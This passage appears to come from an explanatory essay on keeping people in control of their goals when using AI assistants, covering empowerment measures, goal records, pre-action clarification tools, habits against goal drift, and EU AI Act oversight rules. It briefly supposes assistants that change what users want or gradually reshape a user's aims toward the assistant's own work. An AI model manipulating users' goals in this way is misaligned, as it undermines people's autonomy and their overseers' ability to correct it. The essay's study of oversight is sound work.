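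These results are mathematical, so they describe an ideal machine rather than current assistants. The original game also treats the person's values as fixed. If the assistant could change what its user wanted while it waited for an answer, it would learn much less from the user's approval about the user's original goal.

### Keeping a person's options open

An assistant could also try to increase what a person is able to do without working out what they want. Researchers measure this ability as empowerment:

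*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the person's action and *S* is the state that follows. *I*(*A*; *S*) is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among their actions. If each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the person can bring about. Someone in a wheelchair who can reach four places in a closed room has an empowerment of 2 bits. If a robot opens the door so that the person can reach 16 places, empowerment rises to 4 bits. The robot can do this without guessing where the person wants to go.

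Yuqing Du and colleagues tested this idea in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). In simulations, their method avoided some of the failures of assistants that infer a person's goal, such as those that occur when the real goal is missing from the assistant's list of possible goals. In a study with people steering a simulated spacecraft, an approximate version of the method helped them land.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, applies the idea to programming. Their assistant writes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. The study measured preference and acceptance over short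 tasks, so it can't show whether programmers kept more control over what they built.

Empowerment counts every option equally, however little the person cares about it. If the robot can open only one door, a corridor with 16 broom cupboards scores higher than the bathroom the user needs. Some people also want fewer options. A gambler who asks an assistant to block betting sites gives up options to protect a higher-level goal, but an assistant that only maximised empowerment would leave the sites open. The agency score of Mitelut and colleagues avoids this problem by weighting each goal by its worth, but somebody has to judge that worth.

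Giving one person more options can also harm someone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner showed in simulations that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards.

### Writing goals down

A machine given a person's goal can serve it without relying on guesses or a count of options. This is one reason for the goal records that Molinaro and colleagues propose, which would link each task to the broader aim behind it and show where progress on one goal hinders another. An assistant asked to summarise a report could then check whether the user was preparing for a meeting or writing a proposal.

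Molinaro and colleagues have not tested such a system, but older research supports parts of the idea. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues combined 138 studies in 2016 and found that prompting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals (*d* = 0.40). The effect was larger when people physically recorded their progress.

Getting the right goals into the record is harder. In experiments by Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney (2008), people who listed their objectives for a decision left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant on a longer list. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want AI systems to suggest goals and people to decide which to endorse.

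Letting the system suggest goals for a person to endorse would catch goals the person left out, but it could also introduce goals they might never have thought of. The choice blindness experiments suggest that clicking "endorse" is weak evidence that the person already had the goal. A record of a person's goals would protect them better if it kept their original words, with the date and author of every change. Workers might not write down what they really want if their employer could read the record.

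### Correcting the machine before it acts

People can also check a machine's assumptions before it acts. The tool that Wang and Pushkarna tested with eight colleagues turns a creative request into a diagram. Solid borders mark what the user asked for and dashed borders mark what the AI system added, so a user who asks for a cat's party can see that the system added a patio. The tool also displays questions with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button for choices the user would rather leave to it. Users set how freely the tool may add things, whereas Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that adjust their level of help based on the user's inferred fatigue or engagement.

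Participants' average ratings were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for sense of control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship, on a scale where 3 meant no change. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools, but they disagreed about the diagram. These ratings are only a first indication, because the study had no control group and the participants worked at the same institution as the researchers.

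The questions seem to have helped some people work out what they wanted. One designer said the questions exposed unexamined assumptions, but also said of the tool, "It inserted itself into my creativity." Asking questions early gives a person more power to change the outcome, but offering a short list of answers can steer them. Letting people answer in their own words before they see any options could reduce this risk.

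Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. Their statistical model gives the following differences from a robot that users steer themselves, on a five-point scale of felt agency:

- 0.87 points lower for a robot that users teach by demonstration and that then acts alone
- 1.88 points lower for an autonomous robot programmed by its manufacturer
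- 2.00 points lower for a robot that a professional steers remotely

The participants expected to mind a robot acting alone much less if they had taught it themselves. But they were also told that they could take over that robot with a controller, so it isn't clear whether the teaching or the option to take over made the difference. They gave more priority to their own control for riskier jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. Nobody used a robot in the study, so it shows how people expect to feel, not whether they would keep control.

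### Noticing drift and taking breaks

Checks before each task won't catch a change that builds up over months. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose teaching people a few habits to help them notice it. Before starting, a person would decide whether the chatbot is acting as a tool, an adviser or a friend. During the conversation, they would ask for the strongest counterargument, and if they caught themselves rephrasing the same question, they would stop and look for alternatives. Before an important decision, they would consult an independent source and wait for a set time.

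Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose these habits but report no trial of them. Rules that link a specific cue to a specific action may work better than the general warnings that failed with slanted writing assistants. In a 2006 review of 94 tests, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that such "if-then" plans helped people achieve their goals (*d* = 0.65). But those tests mostly concerned goals that people already held. Someone whose goals have drifted may follow every rule and still judge the results by their new standards. They may also never meet the cue, because their questions can narrow gradually without repeating.

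Time away from the machine may help people keep control of their goals even if they haven't noticed its influence. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Several weeks after the break, this group still used the app about 22% less than the control group. Some of them had apparently learned during the break that they wanted less of it. The group also knew less about the news by the end of the four weeks. The lower use might reflect a broken habit more than a changed goal, and the result may not apply to chatbots, which give personal advice in a way Facebook doesn't.

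Breaks may also preserve skills, provided people practise the right ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. An office worker who spends an afternoon without an assistant may therefore gain little from routine typing, and would probably gain more from deciding what to work on and judging the results.

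### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

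These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight those policies call for. He argued that the policies can therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and shift the blame to the overseers. He wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

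Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) criticise Article 14 for placing the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, because the bias also depends on the workplace, where an overseer may have too many cases or too little time. They also question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. The earlier experiments support this doubt, since some drivers crashed even after researchers had told them about the car's limits.

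A stricter rule could require organisations to plant errors in the work and measure how many their overseers catch, as the test of Claude Code's permission requests did. This would show whether a person can actually overrule the system, though overseers might be more alert if they knew about the test.

Article 14 also does little for people whose goals an AI system has changed. It covers high-risk systems, and a chatbot that someone consults about their life usually isn't one. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that gradually turned a woman who wanted to write stories into a fan of the assistant's stories would probably break neither rule.
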